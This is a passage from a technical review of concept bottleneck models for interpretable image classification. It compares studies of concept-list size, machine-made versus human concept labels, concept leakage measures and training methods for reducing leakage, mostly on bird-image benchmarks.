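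### How many concepts may a decision use?

A CBM can be accurate even if its concepts mean nothing, provided it has enough of them. Srivastava and colleagues proved this for a concept layer made of random numbers. Suppose the backbone supplies d features and a linear classifier with weights w works well on them. Replace the features with k random mixtures of them and train a new linear classifier on the mixtures. Its expected squared error in reproducing the original classifier's output is

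E(k) ≤ λ · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d, and E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. A ResNet-50 supplies 2,048 features. With 1,024 random "concepts" the bound is half of λ‖w‖², and with 2,048 or more the error is zero, because the classifier can undo the mixing completely. The label-free CBM has 4,505 concepts on ImageNet. If its final layer could use all of them freely, its accuracy would tell us nothing about whether the concepts were meaningful. (Experiments with random words point the same way.)

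Limiting the number of concepts per decision closes this loophole and keeps explanations short enough to read. Srivastava and colleagues count the nonzero weights in the final layer, averaged over the classes, and call this the number of effective concepts. With the limit set to 5, VLG-CBM was between 4.27 and 51.09 points more accurate than earlier methods on five datasets. When they averaged accuracy over several limits, the lead was only 0.45 to 29.78 points. The earlier methods therefore seem to depend more on having many concepts, although these figures don't measure the gap from an unconstrained network.

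Zhao and colleagues give an example from LaBo, which had no tight limit. In its explanation of one bird photograph, the five most important concepts contributed about 0.05 to the class score and all the others together contributed 4.12. Someone who read only those five would have seen what produced about 1% of the score. For the same photograph, PS-CBM's top five concepts, which included dark webbed feet and a black beak, accounted for nearly the whole score.

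PS-CBM builds its list by showing GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, a few pictures of each class. It then merges concepts that CLIP finds in the same images. Averaged over 11 datasets, it had 545 concepts, compared with 718 for the label-free CBM, 732 for VLG-CBM and 7,900 for LaBo. Zhao and colleagues also propose a score that rewards short lists:

concept-efficient accuracy = accuracy / (logₖ m)^0.25

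Here m is the number of concepts, and k is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could tell all the classes apart, which is 8 for 200 species. On birds, PS-CBM's accuracy of 70.1% becomes a score of 53.3%, which implies about 500 concepts. With 5,000 concepts the score would still be 49.3%, so making the list ten times as long adds only a mild penalty. The score also counts every concept in the list, while a person reading one explanation cares how many affected that decision.

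Another result from the same paper suggests that short concept lists can also contain hidden class information. PS-CBM can give each class a few exclusive concepts, which no other class shares. Accuracy rose sharply when Zhao and colleagues allowed one exclusive concept per class instead of none, and it levelled off after two. Like VLG-CBM, PS-CBM labels a concept as present only in images of the classes that list it. An exclusive concept is therefore labelled as present for only one species, so a model that learns the concept has nearly learned to recognise that species.

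*AnyBottle* (2026) lets the number of concepts vary from image to image. It ranks the concepts by how much they help correct the CBM's remaining errors, and uses fewer when an early prediction is already confident. Its accuracy stayed close to the black box's on six image and two text datasets. The concepts can come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks features into many components, of which only a few are active at a time. These components have no names, so somebody has to work out what they mean, as with prototypes. CLIP can suggest names, but they may be strange. In Zhao and colleagues' bird examples, an older method of this kind based its decisions on concepts such as "Worcestershire" and "Turkmenistan".

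### Machine labels against expert labels

The most direct test of machine-made labels comes from Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, first posted in 2025. They used three datasets that already had concept labels, which they treated as the truth:

- Shapes3d has computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to say whether a scene contains a red pill.
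- CelebA has 39 concepts here, and the task is to predict the person's gender.
- CUB has the usual 112 bird concepts.

The first check was on the labels themselves. The table gives precision (the share of a model's labels that were right) and then recall (the share of the true labels it found), averaged over concepts.

| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
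| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels were worst on Shapes3d, where the concepts are simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic scenes look too different from the images these models were trained on. Grounding DINO's result on birds is surprisingly good for properties as subtle as a buff-coloured nape. If the detector searched only for the concepts of each bird's own species, as in the original VLG-CBM, the species label already supplied much of the answer.

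They then trained five kinds of CBM five times on each dataset, for a total of 75 models. One kind was trained on the human labels and one on LLaVA's answers, and the others were LaBo, the label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. All five used the same list of concepts, so differences between them reflect the labels and training rather than the vocabulary. The table gives the F1 score for the class, which combines precision and recall, and then a score for how well the model ranked images by each concept.

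| Model | Shapes3d: class / concepts | CelebA: class / concepts | CUB: class / concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CBM with LLaVA's labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

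The label-free CBM was almost as good as the human-labelled one at recognising birds (0.68 against 0.69), but its concept score was much lower (0.25 against 0.91). On CelebA, all the machine-labelled models predicted gender at least as well as the human-labelled CBM but were worse at predicting the concepts. So a small accuracy gap is not evidence that the concepts are right.

The concept scores are safest for comparing the models with one another. Debole and colleagues describe them as areas under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 0.5. But some are as low as 0.17, which would mean that the models systematically ranked images backwards, so the scores may be on a different scale.

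LaBo's poor result on CUB is more likely due to its small vocabulary than to its backbone, since it normally uses thousands of concepts and had only 112 here. Debole and colleagues attribute the result to the backbone, which had never trained on those birds, but LaBo reached 66.8% accuracy in a rerun by Zhao and colleagues that also used CLIP features without special bird training. Debole and colleagues also suspect that larger vocabularies explain why the original papers reported higher accuracy. Some of the extra concepts in those vocabularies can't describe a bird's appearance. Their examples for CUB include "A Mohs hardness of 10" from the label-free CBM and "A trackpad or mouse" from VLG-CBM, whose detector should have removed it.

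Three further measures describe the quality of the concepts:

- Disentanglement is 1 if each predicted concept carries information about only one true concept, and 0 if it depends equally on all of them.
- Impurity measures how far the relations among predicted concepts depart from those among the true ones, so lower is better.
- Leakage measures how much better a simple classifier predicts the class from predicted concepts than from true ones.

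On CUB, disentanglement was 0.75 for the human-labelled CBM, 0.60 for VLG-CBM and at most 0.27 for the other three. The human-labelled CBM also had the best disentanglement and impurity on the other two datasets. The ranking on leakage varied by dataset. On CelebA, leakage was 0.41 with human labels, 0.42 for LaBo, 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.99 with LLaVA's labels, while on CUB it was highest with human labels, at 0.10.

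In Debole and colleagues' measurements, models with more accurate concepts usually had cleaner ones too. Concept accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity. The abstract says that "concept accuracy and quality are not strongly correlated", which the measurements support only for leakage, a quality measure with no clear relation to the other two. The finding that *class* accuracy is a poor guide to the concepts is better supported.

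Class accuracy rose with leakage (correlation 0.64 overall and 0.97 on CUB). Part of this correlation comes from how leakage is measured, because a model that predicts classes poorly is unlikely to outperform the true concepts.

### Tests in which researchers control the labels

Researchers can rarely change one thing about the labels in a real dataset while keeping the rest fixed. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore generated images of two types of fictional robots, distinguished by features such as the shape of the head or feet. An unconstrained network classified 88% of them correctly. The training images showed only six of the ten kinds of feet.

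One study compared several ways of choosing and labelling the concepts, then corrected the models' concept predictions with the true values. For the three machine-made concept sets, it used a label-free concept bottleneck model (CBM). The table also includes a concept embedding model (CEM).

| Concepts and labels | CBM | CBM, corrected | CEM | CEM, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts from the true rule, true labels | 84.5% | 92.0% | 84.2% | 89.2% |
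| Concepts visible in the training images, true labels | 77.6% | 85.7% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| The same concepts, labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Concepts from a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 85.3% | 85.2% |
| Single words chosen with CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 83.8% | 83.7% |

With the right concepts and labels, the corrected CBM beat the unconstrained network by 4 points. When its concepts came from the training images, it stayed about 2 points behind even after every correction. Those concepts included a separate one for each of the six known kinds of feet, so they could not describe the other four, and corrections could not add the missing concepts. This corrected CBM was right on 77% of robots with unfamiliar feet and 92% of the rest.

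Replacing the true labels with CLIP's lowered the CBM's accuracy by 5.7 points. After a person corrected its concept predictions, the model was right only 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the models' concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount although no yes-or-no answer had changed, so the models must have relied on information in the exact scores. The CEM hardly changed on the machine-made sets, but mainly because the procedure corrected only about 5% of the robots. These drawings may be unusually hard for CLIP to label, as the scenes in Shapes3d were, but Skirzyński and colleagues found the same drop after corrections on two real datasets.

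They also let a language model make the corrections. The language model and a simulated human expert each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. Across the two concept sets with true labels, the expert's answers gave the CBM 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections, and the language model's gave it only 11%. On the concepts from the true rule, the language model's corrections made the CBM slightly less accurate. The language model's average accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness because it made most of its mistakes on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

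In a second benchmark, a model judges whether pictured Sudoku boards are valid. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. A single wrong concept can make the model reject a valid board. If the errors are independent, a 1% error rate per concept leaves 24% of valid boards with at least one wrong concept, and a 3% rate leaves 56%. When Skirzyński and colleagues lowered the resolution of the images, accuracy on each concept fell by only a few points, but the share of boards that the CBM could judge with 99% accuracy fell from 80% to 59%. For the unconstrained network, that share was under 5% at either resolution.

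The bottleneck helped when the *class* labels were noisy. With 30% of the training boards wrongly marked as valid or invalid, the unconstrained network lost about 20 points of accuracy and a CBM with a learned final classifier lost about 5. A CBM whose final step applied the rule of Sudoku lost no accuracy, because it didn't need class labels.

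## What is concept leakage, and how much accuracy does it add?

Suppose a CBM has to tell apart two equally common bird species using only the concept "curved beak", and both species have curved beaks. The model gives the concept a score of 0.9 in every photograph of the first species and 0.6 in every photograph of the second. Both scores round to "yes", so concept accuracy is 100%. The true concept value doesn't distinguish the species, because it is always "yes". But a classifier that receives the exact scores can identify every bird by checking whether the score is above 0.75.

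The extra class information in the scores is concept leakage. It makes the explanation misleading, since a reader would think that the model recognised the species by its curved beak. Alshami and colleagues measure it with a formula that Parisini and colleagues proposed in 2025:

concept-to-label leakage = max(0, I(ĉ; y) / H(y) − I(c; y) / H(y))

Here y is the class, c is the true concept value and ĉ is the model's score. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the class without any concept information. For two equally common classes it is 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The mutual information I(ĉ; y) is how much of that uncertainty the score removes, and I(c; y) is how much the true value removes. In the example, the score removes all of it and the true value removes none, so the leakage is 1/1 − 0/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

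Leakage is usually partial, but even a modest leakage value can go with a large gain in accuracy. If the score were 0.9 in 80% of the photographs of the first species and 20% of those of the second, and 0.6 in the rest, I(ĉ; y) would be about 0.28 bits and the leakage would be about 0.28. A classifier could then identify 80% of the birds correctly, compared with only 50% using the true concept.

### Accuracy from irrelevant concepts

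Trained networks leak in a similar way. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images. They trained one network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every remaining image. A second network used the two predicted probabilities to classify each digit as odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, although the true concept values would allow only 50%.

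This works because a probability depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so even confident "no" answers contain information about the image. In this experiment, both scores followed the main direction in which the images varied, and a digit's position along that direction was enough to predict whether it was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

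Margeloiu and colleagues had noticed leakage earlier in 2021. They blamed joint training, which rewards the concept predictor for passing on anything that helps predict the class, and suggested training the concept predictor separately. Mahinpei and colleagues trained it separately, without the odd-or-even labels, and found that it still leaked.

They also replaced the concepts with meaningless ones, each of which split the images into two groups by an arbitrary weighted sum of their pixels. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

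| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that used the pixels directly reached 99%. With 100 random concepts, the yes-or-no values alone gave 78% accuracy, even though they meant nothing, and the scores added 14 points. Under the formula above, information in the true values isn't leakage, so a low leakage figure doesn't prove that the concepts are meaningful.

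In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used data with two input features and three concepts, exactly one of which was true for each example. A classifier given the true concepts was right 74.5% of the time. A CBM reached 95.9% and an unconstrained network 99.3%, a gap of only 3.4 points. But about 21 points of the CBM's accuracy came from leakage, so the small gap doesn't show that the concepts almost determine the class. The CBM's accuracy fell to 89.5% when the concept scores were squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function, which shows that the amount of leakage depends on technical choices that have nothing to do with the concepts.

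Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In a third test, the task was to predict whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model's concepts covered only the first two. If those two have the same sign, they determine the answer. If not, a prediction based on them is no better than chance, so a model using only the true concepts can reach at most 75% accuracy. The jointly trained CBM reached more than 90%, because its scores for the first two numbers also contained information about the third.

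Mahinpei and colleagues then gave the model an extra, unnamed score to represent the missing concept. The extra score didn't reliably pick up that concept, and the named scores still leaked. Removing the correlations between concepts didn't stop the leakage either, since two quantities can be uncorrelated and still contain information about each other.

### What happens to accuracy without leakage

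Rounding every score before the classifier receives it blocks leakage. In the curved-beak example, both species would then give a "yes" and accuracy would fall to 50%. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same result on artificial data with deliberately uninformative concepts, where models reached high accuracy with soft (unrounded) scores but only near 50% with hard (rounded) ones. Information also leaked when soft scores were averaged over many runs of a network with random parts switched off in each run, so the paper recommends rounding each score before averaging.

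Rounding lowers accuracy much less on birds. In the experiments by Havasi and colleagues, a soft joint CBM was only 2.6 points more accurate than a plain hard one. Their autoregressive CBM, which also passes on only yes-or-no values, recovered 2.2 of those points by modeling how the concepts depend on one another. Leakage may therefore have added less than a point, although the comparison is uncertain because the hard models also had a more flexible classifier.

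Leakage can add little accuracy on CUB, because the dataset's 112 class-level concepts nearly identify the species by themselves. It could still affect corrections to the concepts. Havasi and colleagues argue that training the classifier on the concept probabilities distorts those probabilities, which makes the concepts less accurate and corrections less useful.

### Side channels

Class information can also bypass the concepts through a side channel, like the one Havasi and colleagues added when concepts were missing. Some researchers call this leakage too. But a side channel is a separate part of the model, so a user can switch it off and see what changes, which they can't do with information hidden in the score for a concept like "curved beak".

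Debot and Marra use this to measure how much a model depends on its side channel. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the model predicts the same class with and without the side channel. If the two predictions agree on 95% of images, the side channel can add at most 5 points of accuracy, because it changes only 5% of the answers. It could add less, since some of those changes may be for the worse.

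The score is an estimate from a finite set of N images. Debot and Marra use a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to limit the error:

probability that the estimate is off by ε or more ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²)

With CUB's 5,794 test images, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by 2 percentage points or more is at most about 2%. This assumes that future images resemble the test images, so it wouldn't hold for photographs from a very different source.

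A perfect score doesn't rule out leakage. The model in the curved-beak example has no side channel, so it would score 100% even though all of its useful information leaks through the concept.

### Two measures of leakage

The formula of Parisini and colleagues looks at each concept separately and then averages the results. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* considers all the concepts together:

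leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The first term is the uncertainty about the class that remains once all the true concept values are known. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the model's scores are also known. The difference is the information about the class that only the scores supply.

The two measures agree on the curved-beak example but can differ on others. Suppose "red" is the only concept for the cardinals, tanagers, American crows and fish crows in the earlier example, and a faulty model's score for it does not depend on colour. The score is 0.9 for cardinals and American crows and 0.1 for tanagers and fish crows. It carries 1 bit of information about the species, as much as the true colour does, so the concept-to-label formula gives 0. But the score and the true colour together identify the species, so the joint measure gives 1 bit.

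The reverse can happen on CUB. Suppose the "curved beak" score had a different value for each of the 200 species. That score alone would carry all 7.6 bits needed to identify the species, while the true yes-or-no value carries at most 1 bit. The joint measure would still be zero if the 112 true concepts already identified the species, because the scores would add no further information about it.

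| Case | Concept-to-label leakage | Joint measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two species, both with curved beaks | 1 | 1 bit |
| "Red" score that ignores colour | 0 | 1 bit |
| One of 112 scores identifies all 200 species | at least 0.87 | 0 bits |

The joint measure better indicates how much accuracy leakage could add, because it counts only information missing from the full concept set. The concept-to-label measure is more useful for judging whether the explanation for a single concept can be trusted, but it misses information that is useful only when several scores are combined.

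Neither quantity can be measured directly from a model. For the joint measure, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* trains one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then compares how much probability each gives to the correct class. The paper tested this on artificial data with five classes, 50 or 200 concepts and 30 known levels of leakage. The estimates mostly rose and fell with the true leakage, and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. A few estimates were negative, which real leakage cannot be, so estimation errors can be larger than the leakage. The measure also behaved as expected in preliminary tests on soft joint CBMs, but it needs more testing on real data.

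### Leakage and accuracy in CBM-Bench

In their benchmark, Alshami and colleagues used the concept-to-label measure to compare soft and hard models on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. The hard models had almost no leakage on any dataset. The soft models leaked on all three, least on CUB.

Hard models get low leakage values partly because of how leakage is measured. A yes-or-no value carries at most 1 bit, while naming one of PartImageNet's 158 classes takes up to 7.3 bits, so no single hard concept can have a leakage above about 0.14. Forty such values together could still leak a lot. Accuracy provides a separate check, because a classifier given PartImageNet's true concepts gets only about 12% of images right.

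| Model | Concepts passed on as | Accuracy on PartImageNet | Points above the 12% limit | Average accuracy during deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive CBM | yes or no | 9% | none | 1% |
| Stochastic CBM (amortized) | yes or no | 10% | none | 1% |
| Stochastic CBM (global) | yes or no | 10% | none | 1% |
| Soft CBM | scores | 71% | 59 | 6% |
| CEM | vectors | 75% | 63 | 50% |

Leakage thus accounts for roughly 60 points of the soft models' accuracy, far more than in any of the other tests on photographs. Without leakage, the hard models fell 67 or 68 points short of the unconstrained network. On CUB, the hard models were within a point of that network, which fits the small effect of leakage that Havasi and colleagues found.

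For the last column, Alshami and colleagues deleted concepts one at a time, starting with the most useful for each class, and measured accuracy as they went. The soft CBM's accuracy fell quickly. The CEM stayed accurate for much longer, so its class information must be spread over many concept vectors. An explanation based on its top few concepts would cover only a small part of what the model uses.

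Alshami and colleagues suggest that leakage on CUB is limited because the models predict the concepts so accurately. But the curved-beak example shows that high accuracy alone can't guarantee this. Training that pushes the scores close to 0 or 1 may also help. When the researchers raised the weight of the concept penalties from 0.001 to 1, leakage fell steadily on PartImageNet but hardly changed on CUB.

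### Removing leakage during training

Standard CBM training penalises a score for failing to predict its concept, but not for containing extra information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty for the extra information. Their minimal CBM follows the information-bottleneck principle by training each score to keep only the information needed to predict its concept.

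The model represents each yes-or-no concept by an unbounded score, and the penalty grows with the squared distance between that score and a fixed target of +3 if the concept is present or −3 if it is absent. In the curved-beak example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 correspond to unbounded scores of about 2.2 and 0.4, and the penalty pulls both towards +3. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so once the two scores are close together, the classifier can no longer tell them apart. A weight, γ, sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

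To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties out of the concept list. On CUB, for example, they used 12 randomly chosen attribute groups and withheld the other 15. They then measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about the withheld properties, beyond what the true concepts revealed. Each cell gives class accuracy, then this reduction.

| Model | MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 (animals) |
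|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 100.0% / 35.0% | 72.1% / 19.8% | 77.4% / 3.8% | 91.6% / 1.5% |
| Soft CBM | 99.9% / 28.1% | 73.8% / 18.5% | 77.6% / 3.8% | 91.1% / 1.4% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 24.2% / 28.2% | 68.9% / 18.2% | 75.5% / 3.9% | 89.9% / 1.6% |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 92.7% / 10.7% | 72.4% / 18.0% | 78.3% / 3.4% | 90.6% / 1.0% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 24.9% / 0.0% | 70.5% / 17.6% | 73.5% / 2.4% | 88.7% / 0.7% |

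The task on MPI3D was to recognise an object's shape from concepts that contain very little information about shape. The strictest minimal CBM removed all the measured leakage and lost 75 points of accuracy, so nearly all the shape information in the soft CBM came from leakage. On the other three datasets, the strictest setting was 2.4 to 4.1 points less accurate than the soft CBM.

Much of the leakage remained in the photograph tasks despite those smaller losses, so removing the rest might reduce accuracy further. On CIFAR-10, the reduction in uncertainty fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. On CUB, it fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, with a standard deviation of about a point on each figure.

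The autoregressive CBM looks as leaky as the soft one in this table because Almudévar and colleagues measured its scores before rounding. The classifier never receives the unrounded scores, so the leaked information in them could not raise its accuracy, which was only 24.2% on MPI3D.

Some of the leaked information was useless for the task. On MPI3D, the soft CBM's scores reduced the uncertainty about the object's vertical position by 7.4%, although position had nothing to do with shape. The minimal CBM removed this leakage completely even at low γ, presumably because removing it did not reduce accuracy.

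The minimal CBM also responded better to corrections. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, correcting many concepts sometimes made the soft CBM worse, while the minimal CBM with low or medium γ improved the most. On AwA2, where little information leaked, all the models responded about equally well.

Alshami and colleagues also tested the minimal CBM, with γ set to 0.3. It reached 72% accuracy on PartImageNet, 60 points above the limit for true concepts, so at this setting it still leaked about as much useful information as an ordinary soft CBM. The penalty has to be strong before it blocks much leakage, and users have to choose its strength without knowing what information the concepts lack.

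### Is some leakage useful?

Removing leakage may be the wrong goal when important concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that this is the normal situation, because concepts are expensive to label and nobody can list all the useful ones in advance. A model that strictly follows an incomplete list has to be inaccurate, and people will probably not use it. The better aim, in this view, is "benign leakage", which has two properties:

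- Sufficiency: the model keeps the information about the class that the named concepts lack.
- Localization: the information about each named concept stays in a known part of the representation, so that a correction changes that part and leaves the rest alone.

Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss to encourage both. The model predicts the class a second time with every concept set to its true value, and training penalises mistakes in this second prediction too. The classifier is therefore trained to use corrected concepts together with the leaked information. This lengthened training by about 10% for a CEM.

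The main experiment used CUB with only 22 concepts. A hybrid CBM, whose classifier received these concepts and 500 unnamed numbers, reached 73.3% accuracy. An independent CBM, whose classifier learned from true concept labels and so could not exploit leakage, reached 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. The hybrid model also remained much more accurate as a simulated user corrected concepts. Without the extra loss, it barely responded to corrections.

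This is good evidence that corrections can still help despite leakage. Alshami and colleagues rate soft models as riskier to correct, but their risk score includes leakage, so it can't show whether leakage causes the added risk.

The claim that leaky models are no less interpretable is harder to accept. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid and independent CBMs and found that 4.3 of the five were the same on average. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starts shared 4.5, and without the extra loss the overlap was only 2.0. So the hybrid model seems to use its named concepts sensibly. But 500 unnamed numbers with small weights can together outweigh five concepts with large ones, much as LaBo's top five concepts contributed only about 1% of a class score. The hybrid model's 26-point lead comes from information that its named concepts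 don't supply.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. That seems to confuse two kinds of explanation. Such a model can't explain why a bird belongs to its species, but its prediction, right or wrong, follows entirely from the listed concepts, so a person can check the whole decision. That isn't possible with the hybrid model.

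A model can also pass the correction test without being trained to predict concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an otherwise ordinary network with the extra loss but no penalty for wrong concept predictions, and it too improved when a simulated user set some of its internal values to the true concepts. Improvement after corrections therefore shows that a model can use concepts when someone supplies them, but not that it relied on them before.

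A path for unnamed information is also a safety concern, because it may let the classifier exploit accidental clues, such as the background of a photograph, while the explanation lists beaks and wings. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges the risk but points out that all neural networks have it. That is true, but avoiding such clues is one reason to use a CBM.

The choice depends on what the model is for. If someone only wants to identify birds and occasionally correct a concept, 26 points of accuracy are probably worth an incomplete explanation, since people in the HIVE study asked for far less in low-risk uses. If the purpose is to check every decision, or to learn which symptoms predict a disease, leakage makes the model unsuitable. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model whose score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease very well. With leakage, the score's success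 is not evidence that tremors themselves are related to the disease.

They also suggest using leakage to improve the concept list. If a model is much more accurate with scores than with yes-or-no values, the list may lack something important, and an expert can look for concepts to add or split.

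## How much of the accuracy on bird images comes from the named concepts?

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of where CBMs and CEMs get their accuracy on CUB. A classifier that received only a CEM's concept scores identified 69.7% of the birds, against 76.9% for the CEM itself, so the scores alone can provide most of the accuracy. But much of the species information in such scores seems to come from general cues to the species rather than from the named properties. When the researchers limited each score to a small patch of the photograph, the accuracy achievable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%.

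### What the labels can support

CUB's class-level labels identify the species, so they can't show how much accuracy the named concepts allow. Saralajew and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of classifier to predict the species from the instance-level labels alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time and the others did slightly worse, so the labels seem to limit accuracy more than the choice of classifier does.

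CBMs and CEMs often exceed 70%, but 37.5% is a reference point, not an upper limit. A yes-or-no answer discards detail that a concept score can keep, such as the exact shade of a brown wing. The crowd workers also made mistakes. One marked concepts for a bird's body and tail in a photograph that shows only its head. A model trained on thousands of answers can average out such errors, so its scores may describe a photograph better than the worker did.

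The two sets of labels agree on about 82% of the image–concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers were most certain of, about 55% of the pairs, raises agreement to only about 84%, so uncertain answers aren't the main cause of the mismatch. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept that the majority vote had ruled out for the species. In the rest, the class-level label includes a concept that the worker didn't mark, often because that part of the bird wasn't visible.

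The CBM and CEM in the audit matched about 95% of the class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can only get far above 82% by recognising the species and predicting its typical properties. This is a little too strong. Some of the workers' disagreement with the class-level labels comes from their own mistakes, so a model that identified every visible feature correctly would match those labels more often than the workers did, though no model can detect the colour of legs that are hidden in the image.

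### Recovering the species from the scores

Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint CBM and a CEM three times each, with a ResNet-18 backbone and uncropped photographs. They then trained linear probes to predict the species from the concept scores, from the scores rounded to yes or no, and from the CEM's concept vectors.

| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | From scores | From rounded scores | From vectors |
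|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CEM | class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM | instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| CEM | instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

Predictions from the CEM's scores alone fell short of its own accuracy by 7.2 points with class-level labels and 15.3 points with instance-level labels. The probe on the vectors came within 2 points of the CEM's accuracy in both cases, so the missing information is in the vectors, and a person who reads only the scores doesn't see it.

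The CBM's shortfall of 3.6 points needs a different explanation, because its classifier receives only the scores. The shortfall probably arises because the CBM's classifier was trained together with the backbone, while the probe was trained afterwards. A small part of the CEM's shortfall may have the same cause.

Rounding the concept values made almost no difference with class-level labels. On average, the CEM's rounded values differed from the nearest species' list on only about 4 of 112 concepts, and that species was correct 70.5% of the time. Comparing soft and hard concepts would therefore show hardly any leakage here, even if the model had derived every concept value from the species.

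With instance-level labels, rounding reduced the CEM's recoverable accuracy to 38.8%, close to the 37.5% reference, but the CBM's rounded values still gave 52.1%. So even yes-or-no predictions can reveal more about the species than the workers' answers, though the test doesn't show whether the extra information comes from better concept predictions or from species cues.

### Limiting each score to a small patch

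Saralajew and colleagues built a simple concept model and changed its parts to find out how species information gets into the concept scores. The model compares the features at each position in the image with a learned vector for each concept and uses the highest similarity as that concept's score. A linear probe then predicts the species from these scores alone.

The most important change was to the backbone. Each feature in a ResNet-50 can depend on most or all of the photograph, whereas a BagNet is a similar network in which each feature depends only on a small square of pixels. All models in the table below trained on 224 × 224-pixel photographs cropped to the bird, with only class-level concept labels.

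| Backbone | Patch width | Share of image per patch | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | most or all | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 2.2% | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 0.6% | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 0.2% | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The first step lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5.4. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50's scores comes from outside any single patch. Some of that information is legitimate, since a bird's shape or the pattern of a whole wing doesn't fit into 33 pixels. The next two steps lowered concept accuracy by another 6.3 and 7.8 points, and by then the patches are clearly too small for many concepts.

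The 29-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of patch size, because BagNets and ResNets differ in other ways too. The researchers also didn't test every combination of settings. They note that the BagNet-33 result is near the 37.5% reference, as one would expect if only the named concepts were left. But the reference comes from instance-level labels, and the same model trained on those labels reached only 25.2%, so the agreement is loose.

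With the ResNet-50, making all concepts share one set of features instead of giving each its own lowered concept accuracy from 95.8% to 82.5% and species accuracy from 72.1% to 64.7%. With BagNet-33, species accuracy halved to 20.6%. Separate features are thus needed for good concept predictions in this design, and they don't reduce accuracy.

### What joint training adds

Joint training gives stronger evidence that the concept scores can gain species information even when the model doesn't predict the concepts more accurately. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the BagNet-33 model on species and concepts together, the species accuracy recoverable from its concept scores rose from 42.8% to 55.0%, but its concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

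Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had seen a similar effect on knee X-rays. They trained CBMs with one of the ten concepts at a time. With joint training, the error in the arthritis grade was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, compared with 0.42 with all ten. A classifier given the true value of the single concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80. The jointly trained score must therefore have contained a lot of information about the grade that was unrelated to its concept.

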